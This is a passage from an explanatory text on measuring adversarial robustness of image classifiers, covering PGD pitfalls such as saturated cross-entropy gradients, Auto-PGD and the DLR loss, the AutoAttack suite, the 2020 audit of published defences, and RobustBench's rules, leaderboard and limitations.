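The left-hand column shows the default settings. Forty steps of 2.55 add up to 102, so the default attack could reach the edge of the budget from the original image. It failed because the two low-compute methods had created many local maxima in the loss surface, where a gradient search gets stuck. Mosbach and colleagues plotted the final losses of 10,000 searches per digit and found that, for some digits, only a good starting point led to a high loss.

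Suppose one starting point in a thousand leads to an adversarial example. A single search then has a 0.1% chance of finding one, a hundred searches have a 9.5% chance, and 10,000 searches are almost certain to succeed. Those 10,000 searches require two million gradient computations per image, compared with 40 for the default attack.

The attack settings also changed the ranking. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 16/255, logit squeezing scored 27.0% under default PGD and came first among eight models, ahead of adversarial training at 16.0%. With 400 iterations, a larger step and 100 starts, it scored 1.7% and came sixth, while adversarial training scored 6.7%. The same settings reduced the accuracy of a model that Kannan and colleagues had released for Tiny ImageNet from 31.8% to 3.6%. Adversarial logit pairing did better than the methods that need less compute in some of these tests, but Mosbach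 and colleagues could not tell whether its small advantage over adversarial training came from real robustness or from another distorted loss surface.

These results limit an argument that Mądry and colleagues made for PGD. They observed that searches from many random starts ended at similar losses, and concluded that PGD comes close to the strongest attack that uses only gradients. The observation doesn't hold for the logit-pairing models. Where it does hold, it's only modest evidence, because the searches would also end at similar losses if they all failed for the same reason.

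### When the loss saturates

A very confident network can make all the searches fail together. The network turns its logits z into probabilities p, and the cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the true label's probability:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}},\qquad \mathrm{CE}=-\log p_y$$

Its gradient with respect to the image is

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE}=(p_y-1)\,\nabla_x z_y+\sum_{i\neq y}p_i\,\nabla_x z_i$$

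The term with p_y − 1 gives the direction that lowers the correct class's logit, and the sum gives the direction that raises the other logits.

Suppose a ten-label network computes a logit of 30 for the right label and 0 for the other nine. Then 1 − p_y is about 8 × 10⁻¹³. Networks usually run in 32-bit arithmetic, where numbers just below 1 are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so the computer stores p_y as exactly 1 and the right label's part of the gradient becomes zero. The wrong labels' probabilities, about 9 × 10⁻¹⁴ each, aren't rounded to zero, because 32-bit numbers are much closer together near zero than near 1.

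The gradient that remains can point the wrong way. Suppose that brightening one pixel raises the right logit twice as fast as each of the wrong ones. This makes the network more confident in the right answer, so the attacker should darken the pixel. But the rounded gradient includes only the rise in the wrong logits, so PGD brightens it.

If the gap between the correct label's logit and the others exceeds roughly 100, the wrong labels' probabilities also round to zero. In the common 16-bit format, a gap of 30 is more than enough. The whole gradient and its sign are then zero, so PGD stays at its random start however many iterations it runs. A tiny gradient that doesn't round to zero doesn't weaken the attack, because PGD uses only the signs.

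Confidence of this kind can be unrelated to robustness. Multiplying all of a network's logits by the same positive number changes the probabilities but not the order of the labels, so its prediction for each image stays the same. If the network in the example divided its logits by 10, the correct label's probability would be about 0.69 and the gradient would be easy to compute.

Croce and Hein divided the logits of Atzmon and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. Each time, they ran 100 iterations of PGD with cross-entropy on 1,000 test images, at a budget of 0.031 (just under 8/255). With the original logits, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and PGD was ineffective. Dividing the logits gave a much more accurate estimate of robustness without changing any of the model's decisions. If a leaderboard used only this attack, a submitter could therefore climb the ranking,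 even by accident, by multiplying the network's last layer by a large constant.

Saturation explains why the step size made no difference to this model. Accuracy was 78.94% at all three step sizes, compared with 81.30% on clean inputs. When Croce and Hein replaced cross-entropy with a loss based directly on the logits, accuracy fell to between 40.28% and 42.30% at the same step sizes.

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, analysed the rounding in more detail. They define the relative error as the largest possible rounding error divided by the size of the gradient component that the attack needs. This component shrinks as the model grows more confident, so the relative error grows until the component is too small to represent and is lost. They put the largest rounding error at 2⁻¹⁰ in 16-bit, 2⁻²³ in 32-bit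 and 2⁻⁵² in 64-bit arithmetic. The example with a gap of 30 would cause no trouble in 64-bit arithmetic, because 8 × 10⁻¹³ is several thousand times larger than 2⁻⁵².

### Auto-PGD

Croce and Hein proposed a version of PGD that sets its own step size, so that the evaluator chooses only the number of iterations. Auto-PGD starts with steps of 2ε to explore the whole allowed region and shortens them when progress slows. It also has momentum, which means that each move includes part of the previous one. If z⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ is the point that an ordinary PGD step would reach, Auto-PGD moves to

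$$x^{(k+1)}=\Pi\Big(x^{(k)}+0.75\,\big(z^{(k+1)}-x^{(k)}\big)+0.25\,\big(x^{(k)}-x^{(k-1)}\big)\Big)$$

At fixed checkpoints, the algorithm decides whether to halve the step size. With 100 iterations the checkpoints fall at iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, so they get closer together as the search goes on. The step size halves in either of two cases:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
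- The step size didn't change at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far hasn't risen since then.

After halving its step size, Auto-PGD resumes from the best point it has found. In the one-dimensional example, a search that alternates between 0 and 1 raises the loss on only half of its steps. If we ignore momentum, Auto-PGD would halve the step to 0.5 and return to 0, the better of the two points. Its next step would reach δ = 0.5, where the margin is −0.05 and the model is wrong.

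Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD (three step sizes, with and without momentum), all with 100 iterations and five starts. With cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 of 43 models. Most of the exceptions were models on which a step size of 2ε worked best. Six years later, *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still uses Auto-PGD as part of AutoAttack.

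Auto-PGD improves only modestly on ordinary PGD. With cross-entropy loss, the best single version of PGD left an average accuracy of 54.84% across the 43 models, and Auto-PGD left 54.00%. Keeping ordinary PGD but changing the loss reduced the average to about 50.4%. The choice of loss mattered more than the step size, because a better search can't make up for a gradient that has rounded to zero.

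### Losses that do not saturate

One alternative is the Carlini–Wagner (CW) loss, which is the highest wrong-class logit minus the correct-class logit. It is the margin with its sign reversed, so it is positive exactly when the model is wrong. It contains no exponentials, so a logit gap of 30 does not make its gradient vanish. But it still scales with the logits, and Croce and Hein note that an extreme rescaling could in principle mask its gradient too.

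Their own proposal, the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss, removes the scale:

$$\mathrm{DLR}=\frac{\mathrm{CW}}{s_1-s_3},\qquad \mathrm{CW}=\max_{j\neq y}z_j-z_y$$

Here s₁ and s₃ are the highest and third-highest logits. Suppose the right label has a logit of 5 and two others have logits of 3 and 1. The loss is (3 − 5)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. Adding 10 to every logit leaves both differences unchanged, and multiplying every logit by 10 gives −20/40, which is still −0.5. Shifting or scaling up all the logits together therefore leaves the DLR loss unchanged, as it does the model's decisions.

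The denominator uses the third-highest logit because, with the second-highest, the numerator would be exactly minus the denominator for every correctly classified image. The loss would then always be −1 for these images, and the attack would have no gradient to follow.

In Croce and Hein's comparison of the two losses on individual models, CW was up to 21 percentage points worse than DLR and never more than 5 points better. A targeted version of DLR, run in turn against the nine highest-scoring wrong labels, gave a lower accuracy than untargeted DLR with five starts on 35 of 36 models for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Zhang and Xu's model had an accuracy of 49.40% under the untargeted version and 37.54% under the targeted one. On MNIST the targeted version was usually slightly weaker. DLR also needs a useful gradient, so it can fail on models whose output jumps abruptly between values.

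Researchers are still looking for a better loss. Yu and colleagues object that CW and DLR discard most of the logits, so they keep cross-entropy and first divide the logits by the gap between the top two, multiplied by a constant that they derive from their error analysis. They report stronger attacks than with CW or DLR on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (2024) measures the margin between probabilities instead of logits. It claims that the resulting attack outperforms earlier single attacks, but it also combines the attack with others and reports gaps between single and combined attacks.

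### Right for one model, useless for another

Croce and Hein also ran AutoAttack, their suite of attacks that includes Auto-PGD, on the same models. The table compares AutoAttack with a single run of Auto-PGD using cross-entropy. The perturbation budget was 0.031 for Atzmon and colleagues' model and 8/255 for the others.

| CIFAR-10 model | Clean accuracy | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Full suite |
|---|---|---|---|
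| Pang and colleagues | 93.52% | 89.48% | 0.00% |
| Atzmon and colleagues | 81.30% | 79.67% | 40.22% |
| Zhang and Xu | 90.25% | 71.40% | 36.45% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.75% | 44.04% |

For Mądry and colleagues' network, a single run of one attack overestimated the suite's result by less than a point. For Pang and colleagues' network the error was the entire score. A ranking by Auto-PGD with cross-entropy would put Pang and colleagues first and Mądry and colleagues last, and the full suite reverses their places. (These are results from 2020, and the models are no longer at the front of the field.)

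An implausibly high score can identify some models whose robustness PGD overstates, such as Pang and colleagues' model, which lost only four points under attack, but it doesn't identify them all. Four other CIFAR-10 models in the same evaluation had nearly the same accuracy under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, between 56.6% and 57.3%. Under the full suite, they scored 54.92%, 53.42%, 43.48% and 34.22%.

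### Is PGD usually adequate?

PGD takes little compute, and there is good evidence that it works on most models. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, checked PGD on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with an attack called SPSA. Instead of computing gradients, SPSA estimates which direction increases the loss by adding and subtracting random patterns from the image and comparing the resulting losses. The network's accuracy was 47% under PGD and 51% under SPSA, and SPSA succeeded and PGD failed on only 0.2% of the images.

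The best-known figures from the same paper are no evidence against PGD either. Uesato and colleagues reduced two defences' accuracy under attack from 75%, one to under 10% and the other to 0%, and a third's from 36% to under 1%. The higher figures came mostly from transfer attacks, which used the undefended network or a simplified stand-in to make the adversarial examples. One of the defences that had scored 75% cleaned each image with a second network before classifying it, and it had won a public competition against more than a hundred black-box attacks. Uesato and colleagues brought it to 0% with ordinary PGD by computing the gradient through both networks. They define a model's "obscurity" to an attack as the difference between its true vulnerability and the vulnerability the attack reveals. These defences were highly obscure to transfer attacks.

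Croce, Rauber and Hein (2019), in *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness*, attacked ReLU networks with a method that uses no gradient descent and has no step size to tune. The networks' accuracy under this attack was similar to their accuracy under PGD in some cases and significantly lower in others.

Croce and Hein's 2020 evaluation of 25 CIFAR-10 models with a budget of 8/255 gives a rough idea of how often PGD is adequate. On 16 of the models, accuracy against a single run of Auto-PGD with cross-entropy was within five points of accuracy against the full suite. On six, it was more than 20 points higher. By these results, PGD is usually adequate for testing one model picked at random.

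Sorting models by score moves the largest overestimates towards the top of a leaderboard. If the 25 models had been ranked by Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, the top four would all have been among the six with errors of more than 20 points. Carmon and colleagues' model, which has the highest accuracy under the full suite, would have come fifth. Researchers select for overestimates in the same way when they adopt whichever of several new defences gets the best PGD score.

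Because PGD takes little compute, it is also worth running more than once. A second run with a loss based on logits takes about as much compute as the first. Pang and colleagues' model kept about 86% accuracy against PGD with cross-entropy at every step size, but less than 2% against PGD with the CW loss. Two short runs with different losses would have exposed the weakness of this defence, whereas a thousand more iterations with cross-entropy probably would not have.

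### What to publish with a PGD score

Readers can interpret or repeat a PGD test only if the evaluator states:

- the distance, the budget and the scale of the colour values (0 to 1 or 0 to 255);
- the number of iterations, the step size and any rule for changing it;
- whether the search starts at the original image or at a random point, how many starts it uses, and whether one success among them counts against the model;
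- the loss, and any rescaling of the logits;
- whether the attack is untargeted or targeted, and for a targeted attack how many labels it tries and whether any wrong answer counts as a success;
- whether the gradients come from the complete submitted model, including any step that cleans or transforms the image, or from a stand-in;
- the numerical precision, and the number of test images.

Durgule's description of the clothing experiment covers most of this in a few lines: untargeted PGD with cross-entropy, ℓ∞ budgets of 0.1 and 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, 20 steps of ε/4, and three uniformly random starts with the worst result kept for each image. Two more figures would help readers judge whether such a test worked. The share of zero entries in the gradient directly shows saturation, and the accuracy under a second loss shows how much the score depended on the choice of loss.

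## Combining attacks in a public test suite: AutoAttack and RobustBench

No single attack works on every model, and an organiser can't know in advance which one will work on the next submission. Running a set of attacks, called an attack suite, on each submitted model reduces the risk of relying on one that fails. The best-known suite is AutoAttack, by Croce and Hein, which RobustBench uses as its standard test. How much a suite helps depends on which attacks it contains and how the organiser combines their results.

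### Three ways to combine two attacks

Suppose a classifier labels 90 of 100 images correctly. Attack A leaves 60 correct and attack B leaves 62. An organiser could publish the average, 61, or the lower total, 60. A third option is the per-image worst case, which counts an image as correct only if both attacks fail on it. If the 90 images divide as follows, the worst case is 50:

| | B fails | B succeeds |
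|---|---|---|
| A fails | 50 | 10 |
| A succeeds | 12 | 18 |

All three numbers are upper bounds on robust accuracy, because each attack's total is itself an upper bound. The worst case is the tightest of the three. Together, the attacks found adversarial examples for 40 of the 90 images, so none of those 40 count toward robust accuracy, but the lower total still includes the 10 that B broke and A missed.

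An organiser who wants the worst case has to keep each attack's result on every image. With only the totals of 60 and 62, the worst case could be anywhere from 32, if the attacks broke entirely different images, to 60.

Adding a weak attack also raises the average. If the organiser adds a third attack that leaves 88 images correctly classified, the average rises from 61 to 70, although the model hasn't changed. Worst-case accuracy can only fall or stay the same when the suite grows.

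In 2019, Nicholas Carlini criticised DEEPSEC, a benchmark in which Ling and colleagues ran many attacks against many defences. According to Croce and colleagues' summary, he objected that DEEPSEC reports average performance over several attacks instead of the worst case. He also objected that it tests defences under threat models they were not trained for and uses excessively large perturbations.

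### The four attacks in AutoAttack

AutoAttack runs four attacks in this order:

1. Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss, untargeted, in a single run of 100 iterations.
2. Auto-PGD with a targeted DLR loss (the loss that ignores the scale of the logits), for 100 iterations against each of nine wrong labels.
3. FAB, also for 100 iterations against each of nine wrong labels.
4. Square Attack, in a single run of 5,000 queries to the model.

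The nine labels are the highest-scoring wrong ones, which on CIFAR-10 means every wrong label and on ImageNet only nine out of 999.

FAB looks for the smallest change that makes the model wrong, and the attack succeeds if that change fits within the budget. At each step it approximates the boundary between two labels as a flat surface and moves towards the nearest point on it. In the one-dimensional example from the discussion of FGSM, the margin was 0.2 − 1.2δ + 1.4δ², and the model was wrong between about δ = 0.227 and 0.63. At δ = 0 the straight-line approximation reaches zero at 0.2/1.2, or about 0.167. Repeating the calculation from there gives 0.220 and then 0.226, and a slight overshoot crosses the boundary. FAB therefore stops just inside the near edge of the interval that FGSM jumped over.

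Croce and Hein use the targeted version of FAB because the untargeted one needs the gradient of every label's score at each iteration. That is feasible with ten labels but takes too much computation with ImageNet's thousand. The targeted version compares the right label with only one wrong label at a time.

Square Attack is a black-box attack that uses only the model's output scores. It changes a randomly placed square of the image and keeps the change if the scores move towards a wrong answer. It doesn't estimate gradients, so it isn't affected by gradient masking. For example, if a model rounds the image's colour values, a large random change can still change the rounded values and alter the scores.

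Each attack runs only on the images that the model still classifies correctly after the earlier attacks. The order therefore saves computation and has little effect on the final score. An image that the first attack causes the model to misclassify needs at most 100 iterations, while one that the model classifies correctly throughout takes 1,900 iterations of the gradient attacks and 5,000 queries.

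The documentation that Croce and colleagues publish with the RobustBench software includes a small demonstration on Carmon and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model. Of 50 images, the model labels 46 correctly. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy breaks 19 of the 46, and Auto-PGD with the DLR loss breaks one of the remaining 27, which leaves 26, or 52%. An ordinary PGD attack on the same images leaves 58%. (On the full test set, the model scores 59.53% under all four attacks. With 50 images, the standard error is about seven points, so the difference is unremarkable.)

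Croce and Hein kept AutoAttack's settings the same for every model, dataset and distance. Evaluators therefore can't choose a bad step size, and two groups that run the suite on the same model should get nearly the same robust accuracy.

### Why the attacks should differ

Croce and Hein give two reasons for combining dissimilar attacks. Some attacks fail completely on some models, and attacks with similar totals often succeed on different images. Their CIFAR-10 results show both. Xiao and colleagues' model has a budget of 0.031 and the others 8/255, and the averages are plain means of the four attack columns:

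| Model | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 46.7% | 44.04% |
| Wang and Zhang | 69.62% | 29.73% | 29.10% | 66.77% | 48.8% | 26.93% |
| Chan and colleagues | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 33.0% | 0.26% |
| Xiao and colleagues | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 43.0% | 18.50% |

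If an organiser averaged the four results, Wang and Zhang's model would rank above Mądry and colleagues', although its worst-case accuracy is 17 points lower. Chan and colleagues' model would score 33% despite having almost no robustness.

Every attack in the suite except targeted Auto-PGD fails badly on at least one model. Across the models Croce and Hein tested, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy was up to 89 points worse than the best attack on the same model, Square Attack up to 70 and FAB up to 59. Targeted Auto-PGD was never more than 12 points worse. Square Attack is usually the weakest of the four on CIFAR-10, but it was the strongest on Xiao and colleagues' model and on the MNIST models.

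Wang and Zhang's model also illustrates the second reason. Its accuracy was 29.73% under targeted Auto-PGD and 29.10% under FAB, but 26.93% under the whole suite. The model therefore classified at least 2% of the test images correctly under FAB but misclassified them under another attack in the suite.

*Mind the box* (2021) found the same pattern with a version of the suite for the ℓ1 distance, which adds up the absolute changes to all colour values. On all ten CIFAR-10 models in its comparison, the combined score was 0.1 to 3.5 points lower than the score under the best single attack. The best attack varied from model to model.

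### The 2020 audit

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from recent papers, 43 of them trained for the ℓ∞ distance and six for ℓ2. For all but one model, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the paper had reported. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 points for eight.

The exception was a model by Qin and colleagues, whose robust accuracy was 52.84% under AutoAttack and 52.81% in the original paper. They had tested it with a variant of PGD using 180 restarts and 200 iterations, which takes far more computation.

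The corrected figures changed the ranking of the models. Zhang and Xu's model had the highest reported robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, at 68.7%, but it scored 36.45% under AutoAttack, and Carmon and colleagues' model ranked first. Seven models whose developers had reported higher robustness than the 47.04% of Mądry and colleagues' older model were less robust than that model under AutoAttack.

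A single attack was enough for most of the corrections. Targeted Auto-PGD alone gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported for 45 of the 49 models, FAB for 39, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy for 21 and Square Attack for 17. AutoAttack takes about as much computation as the papers' own tests did on average, so the problem with the original evaluations was mostly poor attacks rather than too little computation.

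Croce and Hein also tested nine configurations of randomised defences, whose output for the same image can vary between runs. They adapted the suite by averaging 20 gradient computations at each step, and they dropped FAB because it stops so close to the decision boundary that a small random variation can undo the attack. AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than reported in all nine cases, by more than 10 percentage points in seven. For JEM-10, accuracy fell from a reported 47.6% to 9.92%.

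The audit is an incomplete survey of the field because several research groups didn't answer Croce and Hein's requests or couldn't supply a model. Some of the reported figures also came from only part of the test set. Neither problem seems large enough to explain drops of 30 points.

If AutoAttack gives a model a lower score than the original paper did, it was the better test, but the score doesn't show how close the result is to the model's true robust accuracy. For a few networks, proofs provide a lower bound on that accuracy. An MNIST network by Zhang and colleagues scored 93.96% under AutoAttack and has a verified robust accuracy of at least 93.32%. A CIFAR-10 network trained by the same method scores 32.64% on RobustBench, with a proven lower bound of 32.24%. So AutoAttack overestimated the robust accuracy of these two networks by at most 0.64 and 0.40 percentage points. But their developers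 trained them to be easy to verify, which may also make their robustness easier to estimate accurately with attacks. No comparable lower bound exists for the models at the top of the leaderboard.

Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence and don't claim that it is the strongest possible attack.

### RobustBench's rules

RobustBench turned the audit into a leaderboard that runs a standard suite of attacks on every new entry and has no closing date. RobustML, an earlier public site, collected robustness claims and relied on outside researchers to test them, but Croce and colleagues found that such tests didn't arrive often enough. Competitions in 2017 and 2018 had fixed deadlines, so their rankings covered only the defences available at the time.

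RobustBench keeps a separate ranking for each dataset and threat model. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the perturbation budgets are 8/255 for ℓ∞ and 0.5 for ℓ2. On ImageNet, the ℓ∞ budget is 4/255. Further rankings cover common corruptions such as fog and noise. These involve no attacker, so RobustBench averages accuracy over corruption types and severities instead of taking the worst case.

The separate rankings matter because robustness to one type of perturbation often doesn't carry over to another. In *Mind the box*, a model by Carmon and colleagues kept 8.3% accuracy at an ℓ1 budget of 12, while their entry in the ℓ∞ ranking scores 59.53%.

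To enter, researchers need a public paper and must share the trained model, either publicly or privately. The organisers then run AutoAttack on it themselves. If the developers have already run AutoAttack, the organisers can list the model temporarily before receiving it. They label such an entry "unverified" and may remove it if the model never arrives.

Croce and colleagues accept only models that satisfy three conditions, each of which excludes a way to make attacks fail without making the model robust:

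- **The gradients must generally not be zero.** A model that rounds its inputs can have zero gradients almost everywhere, which defeats three of AutoAttack's four attacks. Attacks without gradients are generally weaker, and the alternative is to replace the rounding step with a smooth approximation, which someone has to design for each model.
- **The output must not be random.** Randomness makes gradients noisy and attacks less effective. It also makes the score itself ambiguous, because the same model can be right about an image on one run and wrong on the next. The definition of robust accuracy needs a single answer per image.
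- **The model must not solve an optimisation problem each time it classifies an image.** Some defences search for a cleaned-up version of the picture before they label it. Computing a gradient through such a search is very difficult or extremely expensive, so evaluators usually have to build an attack by hand.

These rules exclude some models that might be robust. Randomised smoothing, for instance, classifies many noisy copies of an image and can come with a robustness certificate, but it is excluded because it has a random component. Croce and colleagues acknowledge the possible bias and say they will relax the rules if reliable standard tests for the excluded models appear. They accept the bias because they think a narrower leaderboard with accurate scores is more useful than an open one with drastically inflated scores. That seems right for a ranking, but it means a defence's absence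 from RobustBench is no evidence against it.

### A warning from the black-box attack

The conditions don't exclude every misleading model. Xiao and colleagues' defence, k-winners-take-all, keeps only the largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A small change to the image can change which values are largest, so the output can jump and the local gradient is a poor guide to how it will change. The model still has gradients, has no random component and runs no optimisation, so it meets all three.

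Xiao and colleagues reported 52.4% robust accuracy for their defence. FAB didn't lower the model's accuracy at all, but Square Attack alone reduced it from 79.28% to 20.44%, and the full suite reduced it to 18.50%. A black-box attack should not beat attacks that know the model's parameters, so Croce and colleagues took Square Attack's success as a sign that the true robust accuracy was even lower. When they ran Square Attack with 30 random starts instead of one, accuracy dropped to 7.40%. According to a note on RobustBench, an attack designed for this defence reduced the accuracy of another model that used it to 0.16%.

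Because of this case, AutoAttack now gives a warning whenever Square Attack lowers the score more than 0.2 points below the result of the white-box attacks. For CIFAR-10, 0.2 points is 20 of the 10,000 test images. RobustBench marks the entry as potentially unreliable, and the organisers run further attacks and invite others to do the same.

The warning takes little extra compute, since the suite runs Square Attack anyway, but it can reveal masked gradients only if Square Attack gets past them. If a defence stops both the white-box attacks and Square Attack, the model gets a high score and no warning.

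### The "best known" column

RobustBench also accepts results from attacks other than AutoAttack if they stay within the budget, including adaptive attacks, which researchers design for a particular model. The leaderboard shows each model's accuracy under AutoAttack in one column and the lowest accuracy anyone has reported to it in another, labelled "best known". It sorts models by the "best known" column. This applies the worst-case principle across research groups, because a valid adversarial example counts against a model no matter who found it.

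In April 2026, the CIFAR-10 ranking for ℓ∞ had 99 rows, including an ordinarily trained model for comparison. In 16 of them, the best known figure was below AutoAttack's. Eleven of these corrections came from adding one more attack, called MultiTargeted, and none of the eleven exceeded 0.13 points. The larger corrections concern unusual models. In four cases, three from CIFAR-10 and one from the RobustBench ranking for CIFAR-100, developers had added a component to a network that was already on the leaderboard:

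| Added component and original network | AutoAttack | Best known | Original network, best known |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse on Bartoldson and colleagues' network | 75.28% | 73.10% | 73.71% |
| MeanSparse on Peng and colleagues' network | 72.08% | 68.94% | 71.07% |
| Neural ODE block on Rebuffi and colleagues' network | 71.28% | 64.20% | 66.56% |
| MeanSparse on Wang and colleagues' network (CIFAR-100) | 44.78% | 42.25% | 42.66% |

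AutoAttack's figures show each addition improving the original network by one to five points, but the best known figures show each making it slightly worse. This removes the evidence that the additions help, though it doesn't prove that they do harm, because researchers may have attacked the modified networks harder than the originals. A leaderboard sorted by AutoAttack alone would have put MeanSparse first on CIFAR-10.

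The MeanSparse operation suppresses small variations in a trained network's internal features. *MeanSparse* (2024) tested it with an adaptive attack, a version of PGD that penalises changes to the features the operation affects. On a small network, this attack lowered accuracy more than ordinary 50-step PGD, but the paper still reported a significant gain from MeanSparse. The best known figures came from a different attack, Auto-PGD with a smooth approximation of the operation for computing gradients.

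The two columns agree in the other 83 rows. This may be because other attacks failed to improve on AutoAttack, or because nobody submitted another result. The leaderboard doesn't show which, so agreement is weak evidence that a score is tight.

### Where the leaderboard stands

In April 2026, the top CIFAR-10 entry for ℓ∞ on RobustBench was a very large 2024 network by Bartoldson and colleagues, with 93.68% clean accuracy. Its accuracy under attack was 73.71%, up from 59.53% for the best model in Croce and Hein's 2020 audit and 66.56% for the leader when the RobustBench paper was finalized in 2021.

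The latest packaged release of the software, from April 2025, lists a large vision transformer trained with a method called MIMIR in first place on ImageNet, with 78.62% clean accuracy and 59.68% robust accuracy at 4/255. The second entry, by Liu and colleagues, has 59.56% robust accuracy. The documentation's example evaluation of an ImageNet model uses 5,000 images. With that many, the gap is six images, and a different sample could easily reverse the order.

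New entries to RobustBench have become rare. No CIFAR-10 entry comes from a paper published after 2024, and the most recent preprint in the ImageNet ranking dates from September 2024. At the end of August 2025, the open-source software index Ecosyste.ms listed the last change to RobustBench's code as 31 March 2025. The project was not archived, and its maintainers had published the packaged release on 11 April. RobustBench therefore looks dormant, though not closed. Its rankings are a good record of the field up to 2024, but the top entry may not be the most robust model in late 2026. AutoAttack remains in use, for example in Pan and Yao's comparison of fast training methods.

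### Is the attack realistic?

Lorenz and colleagues question the whole approach in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021). They argue that AutoAttack with a budget of 8/255 alters images so strongly that even simple detectors recognise almost all of them, so a system that rejected suspicious images would stop it. They found that other attacks did better against such a system, even after they had tuned AutoAttack's budget. They also report that AutoAttack becomes less effective as image resolution increases, while the other attacks do not.

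The detection results concern a different threat model. RobustBench tests whether any change within the budget makes the classifier wrong, so an adversarial example counts even if a detector would notice it. Auto-PGD searches for the change that most increases the loss within that budget, without limiting how detectable the change is. If the system under test included a detector, an evaluator would need an attack designed to fool both the classifier and the detector.

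The objection is a reason not to read a RobustBench score as the chance that a deployed system survives an attack, and Croce and colleagues agree that a good score doesn't guarantee safety in practice. The resolution result is a more serious problem for the leaderboard's purpose. If AutoAttack misses more adversarial examples on larger images, the ImageNet scores are looser upper bounds on robust accuracy than the CIFAR-10 scores, and readers couldn't tell this from the ranking.

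### The cost in clean accuracy

A ranking by robust accuracy alone can hide a loss of accuracy on ordinary images. When Croce and colleagues analysed the early entries, every model with high robustness at 8/255 had noticeably lower clean accuracy than an ordinarily trained one. The gap has since narrowed. The ordinary CIFAR-10 model on the leaderboard has 94.78% clean accuracy, compared with 87.14% for Mądry and colleagues' network and 93.68% for the current leader. But the leader is a much larger network trained on far more images, and an ordinary model of the same size trained on as many images would probably do better than 94.78%.

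The trade-off can affect which model is preferable. On CIFAR-100, Wang and colleagues' leading network has 75.22% clean and 42.66% robust accuracy, while MixedNUTS, a combination of two networks, has 83.08% and 41.80%. Suppose an attacker alters a fraction q of the images and the robust accuracies are exact. The expected accuracy is then

$$(1-q)\cdot\text{clean accuracy}+q\cdot\text{robust accuracy}$$

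MixedNUTS ranks third on RobustBench, behind two models whose accuracy on unaltered images is about eight points lower. It classifies more images correctly overall than those two unless the attacker alters more than about 90% of the images. RobustBench publishes clean accuracy next to the robust score, so readers can calculate this themselves, but the ranking doesn't reflect it.

### Extra data and larger networks

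Two models' scores can also differ because of their training data rather than their training method. The clearest comparison on the leaderboard is between two networks of the same size from a 2020 paper by Gowal and colleagues. The one trained with extra images has a best known robust accuracy of 65.87%, and the one trained without them has 57.14%. Many of the new methods on the leaderboard differ from each other by less than these 8.73 percentage points.

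RobustBench's extra-data column doesn't count synthetic images, which another model generates. The leading CIFAR-10 network is listed as using no extra data, although it used 300 million synthetic images, compared with the 50,000 images in CIFAR-10's own training set. A note under the title gives the number of synthetic images. Such images can make up for a large difference in network size. A small network that Gowal and colleagues trained with 100 million synthetic images scores 58.50%, more than their much larger network scored without any.

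The scores are still correct, and someone who wants to download a robust model can use them regardless of where the robustness came from. Comparing training methods, however, requires entries with the same network and the same data, and the leaderboard often has no such pair. Seven CIFAR-10 entries also have a small advantage because they use a budget of 0.031, or about 7.9/255, instead of 8/255.

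### Which attacks belong in the suite?

One research group designed all the attacks in AutoAttack, and several of its members also run RobustBench. An alternative would be to run many attacks on many models with equal computation and assemble the suite from the best performers. The computation must be equal since more restarts or tuning would give an attack an unfair advantage. The choice of models also matters. Croce and colleagues observe that researchers often try new attacks on the same two well-known defences. On Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, the best and second-best attacks differed by only 0.03 points, too little to establish which is better in general.

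Choosing attacks by average performance can leave out one that a suite needs. In the 2020 audit, targeted Auto-PGD alone came within 0.3 points of the full suite on 19 of the 25 CIFAR-10 models with a budget of 8/255. Results on those models would suggest dropping the other three attacks, starting with Square Attack, but only Square Attack showed how fragile Xiao and colleagues' model was. A better measure of an attack's value to a suite is how many images it breaks that the other attacks miss, on a collection of models that includes unusual defences as well as ordinary adversarially trained networks.

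Croce and colleagues say they will adopt a new standard attack if it needs no tuning, needs about as much computation as AutoAttack and consistently outperforms it on many models. Attacks of this kind may have little room left to improve on ordinary networks. MALT, a 2024 attack, gives the best known figure for the leading CIFAR-100 entry, lowering robust accuracy from AutoAttack's 42.67% to 42.66%, a difference of one image in 10,000.

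## Overfitting to known attacks and what held-out attacks reveal

RobustBench publishes its attacks, so developers can run AutoAttack on their own models and adjust the models until the score improves. Some adjustments make a model more robust, while others only make AutoAttack fail more often. An evaluator can distinguish the two by using a held-out attack, which the developers could not tune against.

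A change to a model overfits to an attack if it raises measured robust accuracy under that attack without raising robust accuracy by as much. Write M_A for measured robust accuracy under attack A, f for the model before the change and f′ for the model after it. Overfitting means that M_A goes up and

$$M_A(f')-M_A(f)\;>\;\mathrm{RA}(f')-\mathrm{RA}(f)$$

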